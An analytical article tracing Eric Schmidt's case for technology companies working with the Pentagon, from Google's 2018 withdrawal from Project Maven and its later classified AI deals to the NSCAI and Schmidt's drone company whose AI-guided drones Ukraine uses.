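# Eric Schmidt's case for cooperation between technology companies and the Pentagon after Google left Project Maven

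## Google's withdrawal from Project Maven and its return to military work

Eric Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011, then chaired it and later its parent company, Alphabet, until the end of 2017. From 2016 to 2020 he chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense on technology. From 2019 to 2021 he also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary federal body that advised Congress and the president on AI. In those years he urged technology companies to help the military adopt AI, while Google was backing out of Project Maven, its best-known military AI contract.

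Google's contract covered part of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone video for human analysts. Google joined in 2017, announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract, and pledged that same month not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon run its AI models on classified networks.

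### How Maven worked and how Google joined it

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created Maven on 26 April 2017 with a memo, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017). The team's first task was to automate some of the work of watching drone footage in the campaign against the Islamic State. Gregory Allen (2017), a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, described the tedious work of analysts, who looked at screens, counted cars or people, and typed the counts into PowerPoint or Excel. A team working around the clock got through only a fraction of what one drone filmed, and nobody looked at most of the footage.

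Project Maven trained software to recognise objects in aerial video. People first labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for the initial training sets. The trained software then flagged objects in as many as 38 categories, according to *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the March 2018 Gizmodo article by Conger and Cameron that made Google's role public. An analyst decided what the flagged footage showed and whether it mattered. Analysts on real missions had the first algorithms by early December 2017.

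Google won its share of the work in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, in what The Intercept described as an attempt to conceal the contract. Executives later played down the deal as worth only $9 million, although the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. At the time, Schmidt chaired both Alphabet and the Defense Innovation Board. According to the board's minutes, its members had an "advisory role" on Maven, though a rule separated Schmidt from Google's defense business.

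News of the project spread on an internal mailing list and outraged some employees. Gizmodo reported it about a week later. Google told Gizmodo that it was supplying interfaces to TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, for use on unclassified data. A spokesperson said the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive ...". Schmidt had largely anticipated the dispute at a talk the previous autumn, when he said the industry feared the military-industrial complex "using their stuff to kill people incorrectly".

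### The employees' letter

In April 2018 Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to pull out of Project Maven. More than 3,100 had signed by 4 April (The Washington Times, 2018), and the count later reached about 4,000. The letter's first line, which is also its best known, says that Google "should not be in the business of war" (Global News, *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*).

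The employees' better argument was their reply to Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, who had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. They accepted her assurance but replied that it eliminated only "a narrow set of direct applications". Google was building the tool for a military, which would not be bound by Google's promise and could easily use the tool to help with drone flights and weapons launches once it had it.

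They also rejected the excuse that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part too. They wrote that Google reached directly into the lives of billions of users who trusted it, and that it could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology to third parties. They asked Pichai to cancel the project at once and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology".

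Maven's own backers largely agreed with the letter's central factual point. Allen, who admired the programme, wrote that drone surveillance can also be used to establish whether a person is taking part in hostilities and may therefore be attacked. The letter's warnings about Google's brand and its ability to hire were guesses. The letter also did not address what would follow if Google left and another company stepped in, which is what happened. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm*. The letter therefore makes a strong case about what Google should take part in, but it is a much weaker plan for keeping AI out of drone warfare.

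### Google's decision and its AI Principles

Nearly a dozen employees resigned, and more than 700 academics signed a separate letter. On 1 June 2018, Greene told the cloud staff that Google would work on Maven until the contract ended in March 2019 but would not renew it. The Intercept's sources added that Google had not promised to avoid other military AI contracts.

Later that month Google published its AI Principles. They included four areas in which it would not design or deploy AI:

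- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks);
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance tools that collect or use information in ways "violating internationally accepted norms";
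- anything built for a purpose that conflicts with broadly accepted principles of human rights and international law.

Google added that it would keep working with governments and the military in "many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

Google's rules were much narrower than the ban on "warfare technology" that the employees had asked for. They did not clearly rule out Maven, and a company that wanted to keep the contract could have defended it under them. The principal purpose of software that flags trucks in a video is to save an analyst's time, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how many human decisions lie between the flag and the strike. Google also did not say which norms of surveillance it meant.

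Google remained in the defense market. Its representatives had been handing out pitch sheets at a special-operations trade show in Florida that May, according to Defense One's *Google's Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018). However, FedScoop's *Google's departure from Project Maven was a 'little bit of a canary'* recounts that Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract, around the time it gave up Maven, reportedly over ethical concerns about the military's use of AI.

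### Robert Work's reply

Robert Work, who had left the Pentagon in July 2017, criticised Google's decision to leave Maven at a conference in Washington on 26 June 2018. He conceded that Maven "might end up with us taking a shot", MeriTalk reported, but said it could also save 500 Americans, 500 allies or 500 innocent civilians from attack. He argued that Google's employees had "created an enormous moral hazard for themselves" by ignoring that possibility. He also said the Pentagon had deliberately picked the "least objectionable" use of AI it could find. That fits Allen's account, in which outside experts advised the department to start with a problem where lives were not at stake.

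Work's only evidence was that three teams of seven people, working constantly, could look through about 15 percent of the footage. The 500 lives were hypothetical, and he named no attack that Maven had prevented or would have prevented. The 15 percent figure is a decent argument for automating the job, but it is little evidence that Google's departure did harm. Work didn't show that the software came later or worked worse without Google. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed Maven, said in 2019 that Google's work went "all the way to the end of the contract" and yielded products the Pentagon was very pleased with.

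Other speakers at the conference doubted the use of lives saved as a measure. Heather Roff, a Cambridge researcher, said that counting lives saved obscures a technology's later effects, including the help it might give other countries. Christina Monaco of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency asked how anyone would count the lives saved by an action not taken. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Top Defense Official* shows that Work also had a commercial interest in the field, having recently joined the advisory board of Govini, a data company whose chief executive sat beside him on stage.

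Work also alleged inconsistency. He said that Google had opened an AI centre in China in 2017 and that whatever it did there would end up with the Chinese military, yet he had heard no employee object. He gave no example of such a transfer. Google's staff later criticised the company over China, but their complaint was about a censored search engine.

General James Holmes, who led the Air Force's Air Combat Command, called dissent "part of being an American" but feared that other companies would follow Google in withdrawing, according to Axios' *What we're reading*.

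### The "reset" of 2019

In November 2019 Schmidt appeared onstage at an NSCAI conference in Washington with Shanahan, who by then led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs. Schmidt, who had publicly praised Maven, said he wanted to "put to bed this notion" that Silicon Valley would not work with the military. He said that companies small and large already did. Breaking Defense reported his remarks in *Google To Pentagon*.

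Walker said Google had decided to "press the reset button" on Maven until it had its own principles and review processes. He said the decision concerned "a discrete contract", not Google's willingness to work with the Pentagon. Google still would not build weapons, but he listed current projects with Shanahan's centre in cybersecurity, healthcare and business automation, and others with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on making AI less brittle and combating deepfakes.

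The list of projects supports the second half of Walker's statement, but the "reset" is harder to accept as an explanation. Google let the contract lapse even though it had its principles within weeks of Greene's announcement, about nine months before the contract ended. Staff pressure explains that decision better than a pause for reflection.

Shanahan blamed secrecy, saying that Google's initial reluctance to discuss its role in public had let "wild stories" take hold and that some of the company's Maven engineers had come to feel ostracised. He insisted that Maven was "not a weapons project". Breaking Defense added that the analysis could detect targets for other forces to strike, as the employees had argued.

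### The pledge goes, and classified work begins

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of barred applications. Tiku and De Vynck's *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that an archived copy of Google's website still showed all four on 30 January. The new text commits Google to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with international law and human rights, according to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025). In Google's post *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change by citing a global competition for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports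 national security".

Outsiders could compare a contract with the 2018 list and argue about whether the list covered it. Under the 2025 text, Google itself judges whether its oversight is "appropriate". Google's reasoning had also moved much closer to Schmidt's. Allen reported in 2017 that Schmidt considered leadership in AI critical to economic and military power.

Google's military business grew quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff that runs on Google's Gemini models (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In late April 2026 Google amended an existing Pentagon contract to allow Gemini to be used on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". On 1 May the Pentagon, now also called the War Department, named Google in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* as one of eight companies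 with such agreements.

The contract states that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". It also gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires the company to help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to observe the limits on use. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, read the terms as looser than OpenAI's, but noted that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was giving the Pentagon access to its models, not building custom ones, and called this "a responsible approach to supporting national security"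 (reposted by UAS Vision as *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*).

More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, had signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. They argued that Google could be sure of having no part in the harms only if it rejected all classified work. This is the 2018 argument about losing control of a tool once it is delivered. It is stronger now because the tool is a general-purpose model, the network is secret, and Google has signed away any veto.

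This employee protest had less effect than the one in 2018. The number of employees taking part rose to around a thousand, well short of the 2018 total, and Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. Google could also point out that its rivals OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms. When Anthropic refused them, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", a designation Anthropic challenged in court.

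Resignations continued through the year. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who left in October, told Biddle that she objected to technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war" (*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who resigned the same month, told the BBC that Google's oversight of military uses was not meaningful or sufficient. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

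Google has turned down at least one piece of weapons-related work since it dropped the pledge. Early in 2026 it entered a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to build voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. Its submission was among the successful ones, but it withdrew on 11 February. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites internal records showing that the decision followed an ethics review. Google's spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work where its models are most effective, and did not address questions about the review. Later stages of the contest called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination", work that the 2018 list would very probably have kept Google from bidding on. Google held its 2026 review after it had bid, and it has not said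 publicly what the reviewers objected to.

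## Schmidt's argument for working with the Pentagon

Schmidt was making his case in public months before the dispute over Maven, and its core changed little afterwards. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Private companies, rather than the government, now develop the technology that gives modern weapons most of their advantage.
2. The Pentagon is bad at buying software, so this technology reaches soldiers years late or never.
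3. China has a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it will use AI for its military as well as its economy.
4. Therefore the US government and technology companies must work together, or the United States will lose its military lead.

Schmidt's premises support a conclusion about the country as a whole, but they do not establish that Google or any other particular company has to take part. He expected much of the work to go to other firms.

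### The talk of November 2017

Schmidt made nearly all of this argument in November 2017, while he was still Alphabet's executive chairman, in a public conversation at a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (2017), which published the transcript.

His main example was monitoring. Soldiers spend much of their time watching scenes in which nothing happens, and he said tests had found human error rates of about one-third. A computer can watch such a scene for as long as necessary and alert a person when something changes. He also complained that soldiers were reading data off one screen and typing it into another because the two systems did not connect. His case is most convincing for these modest uses of software.

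He called Maven "very clever" and gave two reasons for liking it. The software only made recommendations to intelligence analysts, so he thought its mistakes would not put lives at risk, a claim Google's employees challenged the following spring. The Pentagon also trained it on open-source data, which is always more plentiful than secret data. Schmidt later said he learned of Google's part in Maven from the press, according to Defense One's *Eric Schmidt Didn't Know That Google Was Working the Pentagon's AI Project* (2018). By his account, he did not know when he praised the project that Google had joined it two months earlier.

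When an audience member asked how large technology companies should deal with the military, Schmidt traced engineers' fear of the military-industrial complex to the Vietnam War and its place in the history of the tech industry. He guessed that people would found new companies "more in alignment with the mission and values of the military", as he later did himself. He pointed to DIUx, a Pentagon unit that was backing small technology firms, including drone makers, and called this "the more likely scenario". He didn't say the engineers' fear was mistaken or call on Google to get over it.

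That prediction leaves a gap in the argument if it is used against Google's withdrawal. If new firms can do the work, the country can get military AI without Google. Schmidt would have needed to show that Google had something the other firms lacked, which he didn't try to do in 2017.

Much of the talk was about China. Schmidt said he had read the Chinese government's AI strategy, which he summarised as a plan to catch up with the United States by 2020, pull ahead by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. He compared the moment to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, which led the United States to create NASA. He wanted cooperation with the Pentagon as part of a larger programme that included more federal money for basic research and visas for foreign scientists, including Iranians.

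### The hearing of April 2018

On 17 April 2018, about two weeks after the Google employees' letter became public, Schmidt testified before the House Armed Services Committee. In his written *Statement of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2018), he called Maven "the most successful DoD effort to deliver AI to date" and urged the Pentagon to continue the work Maven had begun. He wrote that he was testifying as an "interested citizen", not on behalf of the Defense Innovation Board or Alphabet, but the committee's chairman introduced him as appearing only for the board.

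Most of his testimony concerned the second premise. Pentagon officials write a complete specification, invite bids, and often have to wait for a losing bidder's protest to be resolved. The winning contractor builds what the specification describes, delivers it and leaves. Schmidt said this cycle had grown to as long as 15 years, whereas software is usually out of date within two years and needs constant revision.

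Schmidt gave many examples, which are recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Promoting DOD's Culture of Innovation* (2019). A sailor on a minesweeper was delighted that the navy had just upgraded his computer from Windows 95 to Windows XP, a system released in 2001. A new aircraft had an obsolete processor, and its replacement, due in about 2024, would already be obsolete when it arrived. A four-star general had assembled a team of 50 people to fix such problems, but the bureaucracy had taken them away. Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, who sat beside Schmidt, agreed with nearly all of it.

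Schmidt's remedies were mostly organisational. He wanted the Pentagon to start software projects small and cancel those that failed, move to cloud computing, store and label its data so that engineers could train AI on it, and set up a central AI office, which his board had proposed 18 months earlier.

A remark about this AI centre linked Schmidt to the Google dispute. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's Schmidt Says AI Good for Defense as Googlers Disagree* (2018) contrasted him with the protesting employees and quoted him as saying that AI would be useful "for defensive and perhaps offensive purposes". The transcript shows that he was explaining the proposed centre after Representative Jim Langevin asked him which of the board's recommendations mattered most. The remark is good evidence that he accepted offensive uses of AI, but it is no evidence of what he thought of Google's contract or the employees'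 letter.

Representative Elise Stefanik asked Schmidt about Maven and how to overcome technology workers' scepticism. He replied that he could not answer because both organisations had deliberately kept him out of the details. He guessed that the leading companies would agree on principles for the appropriate use of AI, and that the Pentagon would then work out how to deal with them. He was only partly right. Google published its own principles less than two months later, but no common standard followed, as was clear when the companies split over the Pentagon's terms in 2026.

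Near the end, the chairman asked whether the technology industry was reluctant to do business with the Pentagon. Schmidt said that companies were generally interested, but that start-ups feared the overhead costs would put them out of business. He did not mention moral objections, although he had explained them well five months earlier. His answer fits small firms much better than Google, which could afford the paperwork and whose employees objected to the work itself.

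### What he said about Google's withdrawal

Schmidt has often praised Maven, but he has said little about Google's decision to leave it. His most direct comment came in March 2021, in the Hoover Institution's *Eric Schmidt Talks About The Great Sino-US Tech War*. He said that "what happened to Google" had given people the false impression that technology companies did not want to work with the government. He said hundreds of them, including Google, were trying to, and he blamed the government's "byzantine and bizarre" methods for the difficulty.

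In the same interview he said he supported the AI ethics boards that companies use to decide whether a project crosses limits they have set. He called the process "tumultuous" but said the companies had come out of it understanding their goals. This is close to Google's account of a "reset", and it makes it unlikely that he thought the company had behaved disgracefully.

He spoke more sharply a year later, in a talk he gave a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's transcript, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt on How the Pentagon Can Accelerate AI* (2022), he said he had worked "very, very hard" to support Maven and that technology companies were now "actually doing the right thing. What a shock!" The sarcasm implies that some of them had been doing the wrong thing, but he named no company, and reading the remark as a condemnation of Google's withdrawal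 would go too far.

Schmidt's views and Google's 2018 rules were also closer than the public quarrel over Maven might lead one to expect:

| Subject | Google's 2018 rules | Schmidt's stated view |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No AI whose principal purpose is to injure people | AI may serve offensive purposes and will improve targeting, but a person should be in the loop when force is used |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | The US military needs faster surveillance, but should not watch citizens as China does |
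| Risk of harm | Go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Start where a mistake does not cost lives, and treat hacking and errors as engineering problems |
| Law and rights | No purpose that conflicts with accepted principles of law and human rights | AI must respect American values such as liberty, privacy and nondiscrimination |
| Other military work | Continue, for example in cybersecurity and training | Expand it greatly |
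| Who decides | Google | Each company's ethics board, with some consensus across the industry |

Google and Schmidt directly conflict only over the rule on weapons. Google judged a product by its purpose, and Schmidt by whether a person controlled the use of force. Maven arguably passes both tests.

He has been less consistent about who should write the rules for everyone. In 2017 he warned against "premature regulation". The Next Web (2020) reported that in February 2020 he wanted the government to lead the regulation of technology, especially AI. By May 2023 he believed that nobody outside the industry knew enough to set reasonable limits, and he preferred an agreement among the main companies, according to Fortune's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (2023).

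### From the 2020 article to the national commission

In a New York Times article that month, which The Next Web reported on, Schmidt called for more partnerships between government and industry, new ways to fund research, better training for scientists and engineers, and more immigration by technical experts. He also wanted the government to encourage an American competitor to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. His argument now treated the military as one customer among several in an economic contest between the United States and China. Six months later, he told an online audience that Chinese leadership in AI could spread "high-tech authoritarianism" around the world (Vanian, 2020).

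The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave him a chance to turn this into federal policy. Its final report, published in March 2021, ran to some 750 pages. Schmidt told the Hoover Institution that its most important conclusion was that America was not ready to win the coming competition. The main recommendations he described there and in the 2022 talk were these:

- **Leadership:** a technology competitiveness council under the vice president, to coordinate work already going on across the government.
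- **Research:** shared computing power and data for universities, which cannot afford the largest AI experiments, and a national technology foundation to help inventions reach the market.
- **Chips:** a lead of two generations over China in semiconductors, and $30 billion to $40 billion to rebuild manufacturing in the United States.
- **People:** a civilian technical university whose graduates would owe the government several years' work, a reserve corps of technologists, and visas for foreign researchers. About a quarter of all the recommendations concerned talent.

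Fortune reported that the commission also proposed spending $40 billion on AI development, which it called a "modest down payment". Schmidt refused to call these proposals industrial policy. He joked that anyone who proposes an industrial policy in Washington is "dead in the water", and said he wanted the government to choose winning categories, such as AI and chips, but not winning companies. Choosing categories is different from choosing companies, but a $30 billion programme to build chip factories would still be industrial policy under most definitions.

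According to The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022), the report had a far-reaching effect on the government. Glenn Gerstell, a former chief lawyer of the National Security Agency, told the magazine that the report had not been ignored. But in March 2022 Schmidt said that Congress had put about a third of the recommendations into the annual defense bill, and asked what had happened to the rest.

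By then he was pressing for them through the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that grew out of the commission but has no fixed end date. He co-founded it in 2021, chairs it and provides most of its money. It also runs a large trade fair. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war* (Goldman, 2025) described drones buzzing over technology executives and uniformed soldiers at the fair, in a Washington convention centre.

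### Human control of weapons

In the 2017 talk, Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher, asked Schmidt whether an enemy could hack or manipulate a vision system that had replaced thousands of human observers. He answered that a human should be in the loop "in anything involving kinetic activity", meaning the use of physical force, and that this was also the military's position. He said that if a computer reported a missile launch, a person would check another source before acting, in case it was a false alarm.

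The commission opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons. It judged that well-designed and properly tested systems could comply with the laws of war if a human commander or operator authorised their use. It also urged the United States to state publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

In 2022, Schmidt asked an Air Force audience to imagine a ship's captain whose AI system warns him that he has 23 seconds to press a button or die. "Now is that human control?" he asked. He thought almost anyone would press the button. He also described an imaginary war in which North Korea attacks the United States, the United States strikes back and China shuts North Korea down, all within three milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to approve any of it.

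These examples undercut his answer to Bryson, because the safeguard he offered her was time to check, and the captain has almost none. A person is still in the loop, but their approval adds little if the machine supplies both the information and the deadline. Schmidt said the military needed to get its doctrine right on this, but he proposed no rule himself. For slower decisions he still favoured control from the top. He spoke approvingly of a general in Qatar who was asked to authorise a strike based on a six-month-old photograph. The general sent a jet to confirm the target was still there and asked his lawyer whether the strike was legal before he gave the order.

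In 2017 Schmidt was recommending software to help bored analysts. By 2025 he was talking in much more detail about the war in Ukraine and how to survive the cheap weapons already in use there. At a conference that May, he said that small first-person-view drones and Mavic 3s, a commercial model, caused most of the deaths on the front line, according to the Milken Institute's transcript (2025). He also said there was no defense against Russian glide bombs of a tonne or more because they give off no heat for a missile to follow.

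### The China premise and the arms-race objection

Schmidt has usually been right that China would gain on the United States in AI, but wrong about when. In November 2017 he expected the two countries to be at "the same level, possibly" within five years, though he doubted that China would be ahead by then. In January 2020 he told another House committee that the United States was on course to lose its lead in five to ten years, as Bloomberg Law's *Former Google CEO Says China Will Surpass U.S. in AI* (2020) reported. While he chaired the commission, he still thought America was ahead but that China would probably catch up in a few years (CBS News' *Tech giant Eric Schmidt warns China is catching up to U.S*).

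Schmidt's 2017 forecast was for 2022, and his later remarks are evidence against it. In an interview after 2022, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said he had been convinced that China was two to two and a half years behind. He now thought he had been wrong, because Qwen and another new Chinese language model rivalled the best American ones. At the end of 2026, the strongest public models are still American, with the best Chinese models some months behind. China has therefore come close to parity, but later than Schmidt first expected.

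This is decent support for the third premise, but it doesn't show who has the stronger military AI. Schmidt wrote in 2018 that everyone, including America's competitors, had equal access to commercial technology. If so, a few months' lead in language models matters less than how quickly each army puts them to use. China's published plan is evidence of what it intends, not of what its forces can do. Schmidt's complaint about procurement supports his argument more than his warnings about China do, and it would hold even if China were far behind.

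The best objection to his framing is that a race can create the danger it is meant to prevent. If each government treats the other's progress as a reason to hurry, both will field weapons they have not tested properly, and neither will want to stop first. Geoff Odlum of the State Department raised a version of this objection in 2017, when he asked Schmidt about limits on AI to prevent an arms race. Schmidt replied that competition with China need not become an arms race. He doubted that controls would work, because the mathematics was widely known and AI had no equivalent of the fissile material that governments can restrict. He preferred to stay ahead by investing in research and talent.

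His commission later identified advanced chips as something fairly close to fissile material, because they come from a handful of factories. By 2021 Schmidt thought the United States should probably limit China's access to key semiconductor technologies. He still rejected the language of war, telling the Hoover Institution, "We're not at war with China, we are competing with China," and he called a complete break in trade "crazy". When John Yoo, one of the hosts, suggested that China's planners might back the wrong technologies, Schmidt answered that praying for a competitor to fail was not the best strategy.

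That is a good reply to Yoo, but it does not answer Odlum, who worried about what happens when both sides succeed. Schmidt's own language has not always helped his case. In 2022 he told the Air Force it needed "AI supremacy", and in 2023 he compared AI-powered autonomy with nuclear weapons (Bove, 2023, *Eric Schmidt says A.I. could be the military's new nuke*).

He came closest to accepting the objection in March 2025. With Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, he warned that a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligent AI could backfire (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*). They feared that rivals would respond to an American bid for dominance with sabotage or escalation. Their warning was about AI far more capable than people, so Schmidt could consistently keep urging the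 Pentagon to buy better software and more drones. But a rival might respond in much the same way to any military AI it expected to be decisive, and Schmidt has not said where he would draw the line.

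## Schmidt's drone company and its military contracts

In 2023 Schmidt founded the kind of defense company he had predicted in 2017. The company, now called Perennial Autonomy, makes three main drones: the Merops, which destroys other drones in flight; the Bumblebee, a small quadcopter that can carry explosives; and the Hornet, a longer-range strike drone. Ukraine has used all three against Russia, and in 2026 the US military began buying the company's drones in large numbers.

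### From White Stork to Perennial Autonomy

Schmidt quietly launched the company after meeting Ukrainian officials in 2022, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Awards $500M to Perennial Autonomy for Counter-Drone Interceptors Proven in Ukraine*. UAS Vision's *Eric Schmidt's Secret 'White Stork' Project Aims to Build AI Combat Drones* draws on an early 2024 Forbes article that traced the company's beginnings through business filings. The company formally began in August 2023. The next month, a Delaware firm called Swift Beat Holdings changed its name to White Stork Group, after Ukraine's national bird.

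Soon after Forbes published that name, the company changed its name to Project Eagle, according to DroneXL's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's Stealth Venture Accelerates Development*. Schmidt used the name Swift Beat again for a deal with Ukraine in July 2025. By the end of January 2026, the company was winning American contracts as Perennial Autonomy. The US Army gives its former name as Project Eagle, while The Insider's *General AI* (2026) gives it as Swift Beat.

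Schmidt appears to have owned the whole business at the start. Volya Robotics, an Estonian holding company for Swift Beat, listed him as its sole beneficial owner, meaning the only person who ultimately owned it. That evidence is almost three years old, and press reports on the 2026 contracts call him only the founder or backer, so he may have sold a share since.

Schmidt also ran the company, at least in 2025, when he signed the Ukrainian deal as Swift Beat's chief executive. He rarely talks about it. He declined several requests for comment from The New York Times for *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), though he had told a Stanford audience in 2024 that he was "a licensed arms dealer". His recruits came from Apple, SpaceX and Google, so at least some former Google staff were willing to build weapons. Sebastian Thrun, who created Google's research lab X, advised him.

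### The promise of "hundreds of thousands" of drones

On 3 July 2025, in Denmark, Schmidt and Ukraine's defense minister, Rustem Umerov, signed a memorandum in front of President Volodymyr Zelensky. Under it, Swift Beat would expand production and supply Ukraine with drones at cost and on a priority basis. *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025), the Ukrainian president's announcement, gives the quantity as "hundreds of thousands of drones this year", with more to follow in 2026. The memorandum covered interceptors, quadcopters and strike drones. The two sides also planned to develop automated turrets and interceptors for cruise and ballistic missiles.

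The figures for drones that reached Ukraine are much smaller. *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) attributed its figure, which covers an undisclosed period up to April 2026, to a source close to the company. In September, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cited a defence source who said that Ukraine had used that many in three months. Both sources were anonymous, and the one close to the company had an obvious interest in a large number.

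The company probably fell well short of the 2025 figure, although a large, unreported supply of Merops could have made up the difference. Even 200,000 drones that year would have meant almost 17,000 a month, and a year later Ukraine was using only about 3,300 Hornets a month. A Ukrainian pilot also told the Times that Bumblebees were so valuable that teams flew them only on important missions, which seems inconsistent with deliveries in the hundreds of thousands.

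Besides being a customer, Ukraine gave the company data from combat. Several brigades began flying its Bumblebee drones in combat in the winter of 2024–25, with the company's engineers on call. The engineers logged data from each flight and sent the teams software updates. The first Bumblebees needed a professional pilot, but a later version could "fly with a newbie", according to Serhii, a pilot with Ukraine's Khartia Brigade. This closely resembles the constant software revision Schmidt had urged on the Pentagon in 2018.

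### What the three drones do

The Bumblebee is the best documented of the three. The Times described an attack by a pilot, Lipa, and his navigator, Bober, on warehouses in the occupied village of Borysivka, where jamming had already defeated two ordinary attack drones:

1. A surveillance drone spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into the buildings.
2. Lipa flew the Bumblebee over the village. Bober compared its camera picture with a digital map and agreed that they had found the target.
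3. Lipa locked on to the building and flipped a switch that handed control to the software.
4. The drone dived and lost its radio link, but it kept correcting its heading and speed until it hit an outside wall and exploded.

It was unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone. *Ukranian Drones*, another website's repost of the full article, adds that the software puts bright green squares around possible targets, including foot soldiers, bunkers and vehicles, often before the pilot notices them. A sales pamphlet claimed that more than 70 percent of the drone's self-guided attacks were direct hits. Pilots can also fly the drone over the internet. When Schmidt visited Kyiv in the summer of 2025, he watched a team hit a Russian military van from about 300 miles away.

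Reviews were mostly good. Serhii had tested 15 drones of this kind from different makers and ranked the Bumblebee first. The early model had no night cameras, though, and a Russian analyst who studied one thought it was poorly protected against the weather. American forces use the Bumblebee differently, as an interceptor that disables enemy drones by flying into them, according to an Army photo caption in DroneLife (2026).

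The Hornet is a fixed-wing aircraft with a two-metre wingspan that destroys itself when it hits its target. A company pamphlet from early 2025 advertised an 11-pound payload and a range of more than 90 miles (about 145 km). Rozouvan's defence source put the range above 200 km in 2026 and said that most Ukrainian Hornet strikes had used AI guidance and targeting.

The company developed the Merops to stop Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities almost every night. Shaheds have no crew, so the moral question is much easier than with the other two, as long as the Merops does not strike a crewed aircraft by mistake.

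The division of labour between person and software is similar in all three, although the accounts of the Merops and the Hornet are less detailed:

| Step | Bumblebee | Hornet | Merops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Software highlights candidates; people also use maps and other drones | Software can detect targets | Cameras and radio sensors detect targets |
| Choosing it | The pilot | A person, under company policy | A person, according to the Pentagon |
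| Following it | Software, once the pilot locks on | Software | Software |
| Hitting it | Software, even with no radio link | Software | Software |

### Where a person decides

The Borysivka strike meets Schmidt's 2017 standard of a human in the loop. Two people checked the target against a camera picture and a map, and one of them released the weapon.

A stricter version of the standard also requires that the operator be able to call off an attack after approving it. The Bumblebee often does not meet this requirement, by design, because its main advantage over ordinary drones is that it continues an attack when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. This matters less for an empty-looking warehouse than for a moving truck, such as the one a Bumblebee stopped behind Russian lines in January 2025, because civilians can come near a vehicle after the pilot has given up control. Schmidt's 2017 remarks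 do not make clear which version he meant.

A pilot who picks from targets that the software has already marked with green squares is still choosing, but may come to trust the marks. The crew at Borysivka had independent evidence, but a hurried crew might not. Schmidt's own example of the ship's captain shows that he saw this problem.

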